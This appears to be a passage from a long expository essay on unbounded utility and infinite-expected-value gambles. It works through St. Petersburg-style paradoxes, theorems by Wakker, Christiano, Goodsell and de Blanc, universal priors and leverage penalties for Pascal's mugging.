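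Some ways of cutting off a lottery suit this purpose better than others. Suppose we cut off the planet lottery at three planets. Wakker reduces all larger prizes to three, which gives an expected prize of 1.75. In a 1982 book, Fishburn instead conditioned on the prize being at most three, which gives about 1.57. Bruno de Finetti replaced the larger prizes with nothing, which gives 1.375. All three figures approach 2 as the cut-off rises.

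Wakker preferred his method because it also works when probabilities are not countably additive. His example is a gamble that gives a prize of 1 with probability 1/2 and spreads the rest of the probability over prizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so thinly that each has probability zero. The gamble is worth 1/2. Fishburn's method discards the prizes below some positive level and rescales the remaining probabilities, which leaves a sure prize of 1 however low the level is. Wakker's method instead raises those prizes to the level, so the gamble's value falls towards 1/2 as the level falls.

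Because Savage's axioms had turned out to imply bounded utility, Wakker checked that his own conditions did not. He gave an example in which the state is a random number between 0 and 1, outcomes can be any real numbers, and the utility of each outcome is the number itself. This utility function is unbounded above and below, and the resulting preferences meet all his conditions. They can cover, for example, acts whose utility is normally distributed.

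The theorem is supposed to derive the agent's utility function from preferences, so it can't use that function to pick out the acts with finite expected utility. Wakker instead builds the list of these acts in stages from the agent's preferences. The agent first ranks the simple acts, and then all acts whose outcomes lie between two fixed outcomes. An act with a worst outcome but no best one joins the list if some simple act is better than every simple act it dominates. The planet lottery qualifies, because three planets are better than any capped version of it. The St. Petersburg game doesn't, because its shortened versions eventually overtake every simple act. An act with a best outcome but no worst one joins if some simple act is worse than every simple act that dominates it. An act with no limit in either direction joins if its capped versions are already on the list.

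### Two tickets with the same odds

In all these theories, two gambles with the same distribution are equally good. *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2006) shows that this is impossible for some unbounded quantities. It uses de Finetti's theory, in which an agent sets a fair price for each uncertain quantity and will buy or sell at that price. The agent's prices are coherent if no finite set of trades guarantees it a loss.

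Let Z be the payoff of a St. Petersburg game in dollars, and toss one more fair coin. Ticket X pays $2 if the extra coin lands heads and twice Z if it lands tails. Ticket Y does the opposite. Each ticket pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on, just like Z. But one of the tickets always pays $2 while the other pays twice Z, so

X + Y = 2Z + 2.

If Z is 8, for example, one ticket pays $2 and the other $16, for a total of $18, which is $2 more than two payments of $8. An agent indifferent between X and Z, and between Y and Z, would swap both tickets for two payments of Z and lose $2 for certain. To be coherent, it must prefer at least one of the tickets to Z, although X, Y and Z all have the same odds of paying any given amount.

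This argument assumes that the agent values every dollar equally, that it is willing to price the difference between two St. Petersburg payoffs, and that the payoffs have infinite expected value. If Z had a finite expected value, X and Y would have the same one, and the expected values of the equation's two sides would differ by 2, which is impossible. So no three summable quantities with the same distribution can satisfy the equation. More generally, if two quantities have the same distribution and a finite expected value, their expected difference is zero, and an agent that prices them at their expected values is indifferent between them.

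Gambles of finite expected value can still cause the problem if the agent's prices for them differ from their expected values. De Finetti's theory permits this, because coherence concerns only finitely many trades at a time, and no finite set of bets on individual events places an upper limit on the price of the planet lottery. Suppose the lottery pays N planets and an agent prices it at three planets. Ticket X′ pays one planet if an extra coin lands heads and N + 1 if it lands tails, and ticket Y′ does the opposite. Each ticket's payout has the same distribution as N, and together the tickets always pay N + 2.

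If the agent also prices each ticket at three planets, a bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets for six and buy N from it for three. The agent has then spent three planets on balance. It receives N + 2 and hands over N, so it loses one planet whatever happens. With a common price v for all three, the agent avoids a sure loss only if 2v = v + 2, so v must be 2, the expected value. An agent that wants to give tickets with the same odds the same price therefore has a reason to use expected values, and the argument needs only three trades.

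### Gambles that nobody can offer

Users of the forum LessWrong have argued over how to interpret Fishburn's result. One user, Sniffnoy, thinks it shows that utility must be bounded. On this view, preferences come first and a utility function only records them, so someone who starts with an unbounded function, perhaps because it seems right for counting lives, is reasoning backwards. In unfamiliar cases, Sniffnoy trusts basic coherence conditions much more than anyone's judgement about how the value of enormous numbers of lives adds up.

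Sniffnoy argues that either utility is bounded or we can't use expected utility for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. He rejects the second option because almost any real decision might have infinitely many possible outcomes, and he thinks that without P7 an agent's choices in such cases might not follow expected utility. Wakker's theorem provides a third option, since it keeps P7 and covers many gambles with infinitely many outcomes, including the planet lottery, without bounding utility.

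Richard Kennaway draws the opposite lesson from the proof, arguing that if plausible axioms have an implausible consequence, one of them may be false, much as Euclid's axioms turned out to misdescribe physical space. He compares the St. Petersburg game to a function that has no integral. The sine function has an integral over any finite interval but none over the whole real line, and mathematicians accept this instead of concluding that the real numbers must be bounded.

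Sniffnoy objects that nobody has to compare two divergent sums, but an agent offered two gambles has to choose one. A machine whose preferences leave the choice open will still do something, and he asks how this differs from indifference. One difference is that an indifferent agent would choose either gamble if someone improved it slightly, while an agent that couldn't rank the two might still be unable to.

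Kennaway mainly replies that an agent needs no preference between things it cannot encounter. Like Jeffrey, he points out that no casino could cover every prize in the St. Petersburg game. Sniffnoy answers that the agent may be playing against nature instead. There is a nonzero chance that the physical laws that seem to limit what an action can achieve are wrong. He adds that the restriction would be more convincing if one could state it without mentioning utility. Wakker's staged list does this by using only comparisons between acts.

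The casino's resources are also the wrong criterion for deciding which games to include. No bank could cover every prize in the planet lottery either, yet the lottery's expected value is finite. Kennaway admits that no bank could cover every prize in games of that kind, but still wants to include them.

Kennaway later drafted a revision of Savage's axioms that starts with simple acts and adds acts with infinitely many outcomes only as limits of these. Everything that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies his, but his allow unbounded utility. They exclude games like the Pasadena game, whose gains and losses are both infinite on average. The St. Petersburg game and a version that pays a dollar more in every case are both allowed and both have infinite utility, so the agent is indifferent between them and P2 fails for such games. In Fishburn's proof, Kennaway would therefore keep the indifference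 between G and G′ and give up the preference for G′, whereas Wakker would exclude both G and G′ from the acts the agent ranks. Kennaway reports that he posted a four-page version online after a couple of journals rejected the paper.

Another commenter told Kennaway that the question is whether the agent gives any credence to being offered an excluded game, not whether anyone can really offer it. Kennaway replied that probabilities exist only within the framework the axioms set up, and that one does not assign a probability to the choice of framework itself. This is hard to accept if the game might be behind a button on the table. The agent can press the button, but as Hájek and Smithson pointed out, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a St. Petersburg game has infinite expected value, so the act cannot go on Wakker's list. The agent can safely leave such games unranked only if it assigns zero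 probability to reaching one through any act available to it.

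## Must a rational agent rank gambles of infinite expected utility?

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), Paul Christiano gave a short proof that an agent with unbounded utility cannot consistently rank every gamble. Unlike Savage's theory, the proof does not assume that the agent has a utility function, or that its preferences are complete or transitive.

### A gamble that is worse than itself

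The proof has three premises:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would give up any outcome on the list for a half chance of the next one, with some fixed poor outcome otherwise.
- Dominance: if every component of one mixture is worse than the matching component of another, the first mixture is worse, even if there are infinitely many components.

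An agent that counts planets satisfies the second premise. Let the poor outcome be no planets, and let the list be 1, 3, 9, 27 planets and so on. A 50% chance of three planets is worth 1.5 planets, so the agent prefers it to one planet for certain.

The first two columns of the table give the probabilities and prizes of a gamble G. The third column replaces each prize with a 50% chance of the next larger prize.

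| Probability | Prize in G | Replacement | Value of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | half chance of 1 planet | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 planet | half chance of 3 planets | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 planets | half chance of 9 planets | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 planets | half chance of 27 planets | 13.5 |

Every replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so by dominance the new mixture is better than G. But the new mixture gives one planet with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, three planets with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. It gives nothing with probability 1/2, since every replacement gives nothing half the time. These are the same odds as in G, so the agent prefers G to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

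G has infinite expected utility because its prizes contribute 1/4, 3/8, 9/16 and so on, and the terms keep growing. Its expected utility is also infinite under any other utility function that fits the second premise. If the poor outcome has a utility of 0 and the first outcome on the list has a utility of u, the later ones have utilities above 2u, 4u, 8u and so on. Their probabilities only halve at each step, so every prize contributes at least u/4, and the sum is infinite.

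If the expected utility is finite, the replacements produce a different gamble. Suppose the probabilities of nothing, one planet, three planets and so on are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, each a quarter of the one before. This gamble is worth 3/4 of a planet. Replacing each prize with a half chance of the next doubles the chance of every prize, so the new gamble is worth 1.5 planets. The agent prefers it, as dominance requires, without contradiction.

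Christiano considers three ways out and dislikes them all, though he finds it easiest to give up unbounded utilities. An agent could refuse to compare infinitely good gambles, but then it would not care about getting an extra dollar in every possible world. Or it could ignore small probabilities, which breaks dominance even for finite mixtures. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in a thousand. It prefers a 1 in 600 chance of a million planets to one planet for certain. If it gets its chosen option only when a coin lands heads, the options become a 1 in 1,200 chance of a million planets and a 1 in 2 chance of one planet. The agent now ignores the first and takes the second, although the coin affects both equally.

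### When losses are unbounded too

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, weaker premises lead to a contradiction. Each row of the table describes a gamble whose outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The last two columns group the outcomes in two ways and give the average utility of each group. The first two rows come from Christiano's original post and the third from his follow-up.

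| Premise that replaces dominance | Utilities of the outcomes | Grouped in pairs from the start | First outcome alone, then pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every component is worse than X, so is the mixture (and likewise for "better") | 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, … | −1/3, −3, −27, … | 1, 1, 9, … |
| If every component is exactly as good as X, so is the mixture | 1, −2, 4, −8, 16, … | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, … |
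| If every component is at least as good as X, so is the mixture (and likewise for "at most") | 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, … | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, … |

In the first row, one grouping makes the gamble worse than an outcome with utility 0 and the other makes it better. In the third row, the gamble is at most as good as an outcome with utility 0 and at least as good as an outcome with utility 1, so transitivity fails.

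The argument in the second row assumes transitivity and that a mixture of a better and a worse gamble ranks between them. Under the first grouping, the gamble is exactly as good as 0. Under the second, it is a half chance of 1 and a half chance of something as good as 0, so it is better than 0. Christiano added this version after becoming more sympathetic to people who reject dominance, because he found it even stranger to reject the premise that replaces it.

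Like the Pasadena game, all three gambles have gains and losses that are both infinite on average, so none of them is summable.

The follow-up also improves the proof for gains alone. It weakens dominance from "worse" to "at most as good", and adds transitivity and the premise that a mixture of two gambles ranks between them. Without that last premise, an agent could satisfy the others by being indifferent between all infinitely good gambles.

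In terms of planets, the proof starts with a gamble that gives nothing with probability 1/3, one planet with probability 2/9, three with probability 4/27, and so on, each prize three times as large and two-thirds as likely as the one before. Its expected utility is infinite, since the prizes contribute 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 and so on. The proof then removes the one-planet prize and exchanges every remaining prize for twice the chance of the next smaller one, so that a 4/27 chance of three planets becomes an 8/27 chance of one. Neither step improves the gamble, so the original is at least as good as the new gamble. But every prize is a third more likely in the new gamble. The original is equivalent to a three-quarters chance of the new gamble, with nothing otherwise, and should therefore be worse.

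### Paying to avoid information

The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs reached a similar result in *Infinite Prospects* (2021), using the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if someone would prefer B to A whichever of several events occurred, they should prefer B to A before knowing which one will. Decision theorists usually state the principle for finitely many events, but Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinite lists of events.

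Let A and B be separate St. Petersburg games. Any prize from A is finite, and an unplayed B is better than any finite prize. The agent would therefore prefer B after learning the result of A, whatever it was, so by the extended principle it should prefer B now. But the same reasoning with the games switched shows that it should prefer A. Russell and Isaacs hold that the usual arguments for the finite principle support the infinite one equally well, so anyone who rejects the infinite principle can't use those arguments to defend the finite one.

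One of those arguments is a money pump. In a version from the Effective Altruism Forum, an agent holds a gamble A of infinite expected utility, and a genie offers to tell it how A will turn out. The agent can either listen or pay the genie $50 to go away. If it listens, it learns that A will yield some finite amount. The genie then offers to replace A with a new gamble B, which has the same odds, for $100. B still has infinite expected utility, so the agent accepts the trade no matter what it learned about A. If it listens, it therefore ends up with B minus $100, which is worse than A minus $50. An agent that foresees this pays $50 to avoid free and accurate information, although it could have listened and kept A.

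With a gamble of finite expected utility, the agent benefits from the genie's information. Suppose A is the planet lottery, which is worth two planets on average. If the agent learns that A will pay one planet, it gains an average of one by exchanging A for B. If A will pay two or more, it has no reason to exchange. Ignoring the genie's fee, listening raises the expected prize from 2 to 1/2 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.5 planets, so the agent would pay up to half a planet to hear the answer.

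The pump works only on a gamble that is better than each of its possible results. No summable gamble is like this, because a finite average cannot exceed every value that goes into it. A commenter on Christiano's follow-up post suggested restricting the sure-thing principle for this reason. The commenter argued that the St. Petersburg game causes trouble for many theories, so a strange result there is only weak evidence against any one of them. Christiano replied that when gains and losses are both unbounded, the result is a contradiction. He would no longer call an agent an expected utility maximizer if a mixture of gambles that are each better than X could fail to be at least as good as X. But he allowed that an unbounded utility function might describe an agent well in "more limited situations".

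The forum author who described the genie also doubts that the story is realistic, because a genie that could announce any result would need unlimited time and space to write some of them down. He thinks this objection doesn't apply to the theorems about which moral views are consistent, because they don't rely on a genie.

### Populations of unknown size

Zachary Goodsell proved one of those theorems in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (2021). It concerns moral views that rank uncertain futures by the welfare of the people in them, and it shows that three principles conflict:

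- Stochastic dominance: a gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.
- Impartiality: it matters how many people there are at each level of welfare, but not who they are.
- Anteriority: two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing under both and, if they exist, the same chances of each level of welfare.

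The tickets of Seidenfeld and colleagues show how such a conflict can arise. Let X, Y and Z be uncertain numbers, each with the odds of a St. Petersburg prize, related so that X + Y = 2Z + 2. Suppose one future has X people on Earth and Y on Mars, and another has Z on each. Everyone who exists has an equally good life. The kth possible person on each planet exists if that planet has at least k people. Since X and Y have the same odds as Z, every possible person has the same chance of existing in both futures, so by anteriority the futures are equally good. But the first always contains two more people. If extra people with good lives make a future better, impartiality and stochastic dominance imply that the first future is better.

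This is possible only if the expected population is infinite. The expected population is the sum of every possible person's chance of existing. If that sum is finite, two futures that give each person the same chance of existing must have the same expected population, so one cannot always have two more people than the other.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023), Russell proved a related theorem that replaces anteriority with separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice, such as the ancient Egyptians, make no difference to which option is better. It also replaces impartiality with the weaker principle that enough good far away can always make up for harm nearby.

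Every proof of these theorems must use at least one gamble that a summable agent does not rank. Among summable gambles, ranking by expected utility satisfies Christiano's premises and the infinite sure-thing principle, even when utility is unbounded. Ranking futures by expected total welfare likewise satisfies Goodsell and Russell's principles, as long as the expected total of everyone's welfare, in absolute value, is finite. Since each theorem's principles hold together in these cases, they cannot contradict each other there.

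### Can the agent decline to rank them?

A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, whom another participant calls Scott, blamed most of these problems on non-integrable utility. He was not a fan of unbounded utility but thought it acceptable if extremely good and bad events were unlikely enough. Christiano's proof requires the set of gambles an agent ranks to be closed under countable mixing, and under this restriction it would not be.

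Scott guessed, without checking, that some preferences on such a collection satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, can be represented only by an unbounded utility function, and never lead to a St. Petersburg game. The planet counter confirms his guess if it ranks all gambles with a finite expected number of planets.

Scott's proposal lets each gamble in the collection have infinitely many outcomes. Several readers thought he wanted to allow only gambles with finitely many, and he explained that this would be enough but that he meant something more general. Other commenters defended the finite restriction. Christiano objects that even if each decision a person faces has only finitely many outcomes, there may be infinitely many decisions they could face, so the person's parents faced an infinite mixture when they decided how to raise their child. Under Scott's proposal, the parents can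 still rank their options as long as the child's more extreme decisions are improbable enough to keep the mixture summable.

Christiano replied that the broader proposal leaves the agent in a strange position. The agent has no preferences about some gambles, rather than just thinking them unlikely, so they become impossible even in thought experiments. Another commenter did not see why, since an agent can think about a St. Petersburg game while believing that the chance of actually playing it for n flips falls faster, as n grows, than the simplicity of its description would suggest.

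Christiano's objection is too strong, because an agent can leave the game out of its expected-utility ranking and still have preferences about it. It can rank every shortened version, and it can use stochastic dominance to conclude that the full game is better than any fixed number of planets, and that the game plus an extra planet is better than the game alone. Goodsell showed in 2023 that one can extend ordinary expected utility to all gambles in ways that respect stochastic dominance. Outside the summable set, the agent must give up either the infinite versions of independence and the sure-thing principle or a ranking of the gambles that break them.

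In the same exchange, Christiano raised a deeper worry that people's actual beliefs already resemble a St. Petersburg game, at least about quantities such as the number of happy people. The other commenter called this a good point, said it shifted his view a little, and agreed that it was a crux. If Christiano is right, an agent that values each happy person equally cannot dismiss such gambles as hypothetical, because all its options are gambles of this kind.

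### How one infinite gamble spreads

An agent doesn't need to believe in a St. Petersburg game for the game to affect its choices. Christiano imagines a 1 per cent chance of playing and a 99 per cent chance of a billion years of torture. If the torture has a utility of −T, the expected utility is

0.01 × ∞ − 0.99 × T = ∞.

If the percentages are exchanged, giving a 1 per cent chance of the game and a 99 per cent chance of torture, the expected utility is still infinite. An agent that considers only expected utility is therefore indifferent between a 1 per cent chance of torture and a 99 per cent chance of it. Stochastic dominance could break this tie, since a higher chance of the game and a lower chance of torture is better. Christiano grants that his proof does not force anyone to accept this indifference.

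Ordinary choices are harder to rank. Someone who walks past the casino might still change their mind and go in, so walking past also has infinite expected utility. Hájek made the same point about Pascal's wager, where even a life of sin might end in conversion. In an online argument about unlikely gods, one participant complained that a hungry person should be able to decide whether to eat an apple by considering the apple. If eating it and leaving it might both lead to a St. Petersburg game by different obscure routes, expected utility ranks them equally, and stochastic dominance often won't rank them.

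A summable agent avoids this because it gives the full game a probability of zero, but it can still believe in shorter games. Suppose that the agent values dollars equally and the coin is independent of the casino's wealth, and let qₙ be the chance that the casino can keep the game going for at least n flips. Each flip it can cover adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the offer is worth

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … dollars.

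The offer's value in dollars is the expected number of flips that the casino can cover. If qₙ, the probability that the casino can cover at least n flips, is 1/n², the offer is worth about $1.64. If qₙ is 1/n, the offer is worth an infinite amount, although the agent is certain that every game will end.

The first of these beliefs is not especially sceptical, since it allows a one in 10,000 chance that the casino has the more than 10³⁰ dollars needed to cover 100 flips. The offer is worth little only because the game rarely lasts that long. Someone with the same beliefs would assign infinite value to inheriting the casino, because the chance that it owns 2ⁿ dollars would fall much more slowly than 2ⁿ rises. For an agent that might inherit the casino, the probabilities of large fortunes would have to fall much faster to keep the expected value finite.

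### The liar and the open mind

Jeffrey remarked that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, which is a reason to assign the full game a probability of zero. But many philosophers and statisticians accept Cromwell's rule, that only logical impossibilities should be assigned a probability of zero, and an honest offer of the game is logically possible. Physics might allow unlimited resources, for example if people could create new universes and then create more from those.

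The forum author who described the genie gives several arguments for keeping an open mind. The future might last one second longer than whatever limit someone proposes. Nobody seems able to justify complete certainty in any limit, and it would be arrogant to give no weight to people who doubt it. These arguments support an unbounded range of possibilities, but a summable agent can already accept such a range, as the planet distribution shows.

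Another of his arguments does threaten summability. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of the planet distribution but gives a 0.1 per cent chance to a rival theory on which the chance of at least n planets is 1/n. The rival theory has an infinite expected number of planets, so the agent's overall expectation is

0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × ∞ = ∞.

The result is the same if the agent gives the rival theory any nonzero credence. Even a small chance that the agent will later accept the theory is enough, because its present expectation must average over everything it might come to believe.

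The agent can keep most of the rival theory by capping the number of planets. Suppose the chance of at least n planets is 1/n up to 10¹⁰⁰ planets, and zero beyond that. The expected number is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10¹⁰⁰, or about 231, so a 0.1 per cent credence in the capped theory adds only about 0.23 to the agent's expected number of planets. The agent can also spread its credence over infinitely many caps, and the expected number stays finite as long as the average of the caps' logarithms is finite.

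The agent could hardly distinguish the capped theory from the original by observation. Even if it could inspect a thousand separate universes, the chance of finding one above the cap would be less than one in 10⁹⁶ under the original theory. Rejecting the original theory therefore barely changes the agent's predictions. But for the same reason, observation cannot justify the agent's certainty that some cap exists, so that certainty must come from its prior.

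## Does summability demand an unreasonable prior?

The agent in the planet example would be very slow to learn that the universe has many planets. Before seeing any evidence, it gives a universe of n planets a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so it needs about n bits of evidence to accept that there are n planets, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. To accept 10²⁰ planets it would need 10²⁰ bits, which would take about three million years to collect if its eyes supplied a million bits a second.

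A summable prior can be much less severe. If the chance of at least n planets is n⁻¹·², the expected number is finite, and the agent needs only about 80 bits of evidence to accept 10²⁰ planets. But this prior still penalises large numbers for being large, and many people think a prior should penalise only complexity. The number 10¹⁰⁰, for example, is very large but takes only a few symbols to describe.

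### Large numbers with short descriptions

Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky had in mind when he described the mugging, starts from a universal prior. Each hypothesis is a computer program that produces a possible world. A program of L bits has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) points out that this penalty is less strict than it sounds, because anyone who records 20 coin flips ends up believing in a sequence that they would have given a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

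Suppose a program for a universe with a googol planets takes 200 bits. Its weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so this hypothesis adds about 6 × 10³⁹ planets to the expected number. A googolplex, 10 to the power of a googol, takes only slightly longer to describe. If ten more bits are enough, a universe with a googolplex planets is about a thousand times less probable than the first universe, but larger by a factor of nearly a googolplex.

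Yudkowsky grants that the complexity of a mugger's story can justify refusing him if his promise isn't too large. A full description of the magician and his world might take more than 332 bits, which would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and make a promise of a googol lives worth less than one life in expectation. But for a promise of a googolplex lives to be worth that little, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long.

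The universal prior causes the same trouble for any utility function that has no upper limit and is computable, meaning that a program can work out the utility of any outcome as accurately as one likes. Consider a program that does the following:

1. It flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and counts the flips, n.
2. It goes through the possible outcomes one by one until it finds one with a utility of at least 2ⁿ.
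3. It produces that outcome.

The search always ends, because utility has no upper limit. The program has some fixed length L, so its contribution to the agent's expected gains is at least

2⁻ᴸ × (1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …) = ∞.

This is Arrow's construction written as a program. If the hypotheses aren't allowed to flip coins, one can write n into the program with n extra bits. Each version has weight 2⁻ᴸ⁻ⁿ and utility at least 2ⁿ, so it contributes at least 2⁻ᴸ, and the sum over infinitely many versions diverges. If utility has no lower limit, a similar program searches for losses. Bounded functions are summable under any prior, so a computable utility function is summable under the universal prior if and only if it is bounded.

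### De Blanc's theorems

One might hope to stop this program by penalising length more heavily, but no computable penalty is heavy enough. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent facing an unknown environment. The agent enters a number, the environment returns another, and the agent's utility depends on the number returned. After finitely many trials, the agent considers a new input k. De Blanc makes two assumptions:

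- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits the results so far. Some program can calculate a positive minimum for each of these probabilities from the environment's description.
- The absolute value of the agent's utility never falls below some computable function that has no upper limit.

The probabilities and utilities need not themselves be computable. Under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility of k does not converge.

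The proof starts with a list of all programs. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for input k, ignoring programs that run forever. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, some program could find its own position p on the list and return F(p), so B(p) would be at least F(p), a contradiction. If B exceeded F only finitely often, F plus a large enough constant would stay above B, which is also impossible. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Computer scientists call similar sequences Busy Beaver numbers.

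De Blanc turns each program into an environment. The environment repeats all the results seen so far and, for any new input, returns the first number it finds whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The lower bounds on the probabilities of these environments shrink at a computable rate, while the utilities grow as fast as B. Infinitely many terms of the expected-utility sum are therefore at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum cannot converge. Even a prior that gave a program of L bits a weight of one in 3↑↑L would not make it converge.

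A second paper by de Blanc, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), is about an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly, and whose utility depends on its endless sequence of perceptions. He calls utility "computably unbounded" from above if a program can find, for any level of utility, a finite sequence of perceptions that guarantees at least that level, whatever follows. If utility is computably unbounded from above and the prior meets the same conditions as before, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined.

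De Blanc doubted the assumption that only perceptions matter. He compared it to caring about how you perceive your family instead of about your family. Without this assumption, he wrote, the result depends on the utility function. So the second theorem does not apply to an agent that values planets it will never see. But the coin-flipping program is still a problem for that agent if the agent's hypotheses describe whole worlds.

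### A counterexample that failed

One reader of the 2007 paper thought he had found an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. He imagined infinitely many possible worlds and gave world i a probability of 3/4ⁱ. In world i, every action has a utility below 2ⁱ. The expected utility of any action is therefore less than

3 × (2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …) = 3.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example breaks the first assumption. The agent has tried only finitely many inputs, so for each world on the reader's list, another computable world has the same results on those inputs and different ones on all others. De Blanc's agent must give these worlds a positive probability too. The reader accepted the correction and observed that his example would work if an agent could assign zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that no evidence has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis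 that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011.

The theorem therefore applies only to agents that give every computable hypothesis a positive probability, with a minimum that a program can calculate. The second requirement is stronger than it looks, because no program can always tell whether another program will ever return an answer, so the agent must set the minimum without knowing how much utility the hypothesis involves.

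### Unbounded utility that no program can follow

An uncomputable utility function can still be unbounded and summable under the universal prior. The construction that divides by the square root of the remaining probability produces an unbounded, summable function for any prior. De Blanc suggests an agent that values each sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility function has a finite expectation under the prior he uses as an illustration, in which the ith program on a list has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, because describing that program's output takes little more than log₂ i bits, plus a constant.

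His example does not work with the usual weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a utility function can be uncomputable and still not be summable. A program can encode a number's length d in about 2 log₂ d bits and then list its d binary digits, so the numbers of length d have a combined probability at least proportional to 1/d². Most of them have a complexity of about d. Each length therefore adds at least an amount proportional to 1/d, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

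The unbounded functions that are summable under the universal prior are of little use to anyone who wants unbounded utility. Suppose a program could list outcomes worth at least 1, 2, 3 and so on. A coin-flipping program could then offer the entries worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on as St. Petersburg prizes, without calculating any utilities, and the expected utility would be infinite. So if utility is summable, no such list can exist. An agent with such a utility function might prefer more planets without limit, but it could not value them all equally, because the number of planets it needs to reach a utility of 1, 2, 3 and so on would have to outgrow 3↑↑n and every other computable sequence.

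Recent work on universal agents also ends up with bounded utility. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with a utility for each possible history of actions and perceptions. It includes finite histories because some hypotheses eventually stop making predictions, which one can interpret as the agent's death.

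To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require utility to be non-negative and continuous. Continuity means that far enough into an endless history, what happens afterwards can change its utility only by an arbitrarily small amount. In their example without continuity, waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best.

Continuity implies that utility is bounded, because there are only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. If utility had no upper limit, it would have none among the histories that share some particular first step, since finitely many groups that each had an upper limit would have one together. By the same reasoning, it would have no upper limit among the histories that also share some particular second step, then some third step, and so on. These steps form an infinite history, and every finite initial part of it has continuations with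 arbitrarily high utility, which contradicts continuity. Wyeth and Hutter aim to admit a wide range of utility functions, but continuity excludes one that counts planets without limit.

### Penalising leverage

The other solution is to change the prior. In reply to Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of very many others. Yudkowsky explains that if we count someone as responsible only when at most ten people share the decision, and assume that at most ten decisions settle any person's fate, then a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fate of N people. He calls a prior that respects this limit a leverage penalty.

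The penalty must be combined with a penalty for complexity. On its own, it makes every promise to save N lives worth about one life, so the agent would still pay a mugger a penny. Adding one life for every possible N also gives an infinite total. With both penalties, a hypothesis of L bits in which the agent can save N people has a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ/N. It contributes 2⁻ᴸ/N × N = 2⁻ᴸ to the expected number of lives saved, and these contributions add up to at most 1.

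The penalty does not rule out ordinary large stakes. Yudkowsky supposes that the universe could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its future depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room on Earth provides far more evidence than that, provided few other beings in the universe have the same experience.

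Critics found cases that counting people doesn't cover. A mugger might threaten one victim with 3↑↑↑3 years of pain, or promise 3↑↑↑3 paper clips to an agent that wants only paper clips. Yudkowsky's version can cover these cases if it counts events instead of people, since few events can determine what happens in 3↑↑↑3 others. Another critic asked whether bystanders who overhear the mugger but have no leverage themselves may believe him. They may not, because standing next to someone with that much leverage is almost as rare as having it.

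### The value of whole universes

Christiano objected that a leverage penalty addresses the wrong quantity. The penalty makes it improbable that the agent's choice affects 3↑↑↑3 people, but it doesn't lower the probability of a universe that contains them. An agent that values every happy person equally therefore still has infinite expected utility. The penalty can at most make the difference in utility between two acts summable, which would be enough to choose between them if the agent ranked acts by the expected difference.

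Christiano's example is a problem for this too. If a universe can contain 3↑↑↑3 people whose fate depends on one decision, it can also contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations, each deciding whether to eat a sandwich. If they all think alike, an agent that takes this into account will treat its own choice as deciding what happens to 3↑↑↑3 sandwiches. Being one of these people is not improbable, so the leverage penalty does not apply.

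A prior that gives less weight to programs that run longer would penalise the universes themselves. Suppose a program of L bits that runs for T steps has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/T. If every planet takes at least one step to produce, the program can produce at most T planets, so it adds at most 2⁻ᴸ to the expected number of planets, and the total is finite. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because no program can compute in advance how long every other program will run.

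This works only for goods that take time to compute. An agent that values the number on a display gets no protection, because a program can write a number with a thousand digits in about a thousand steps. The prior also favours universes that end at the limit of what the agent's telescopes can see. If a rule for leaving out everything beyond that limit adds 100 bits to a program, the shortened universe becomes more probable than the full one once the full one takes about 10³⁰ times as long to compute.

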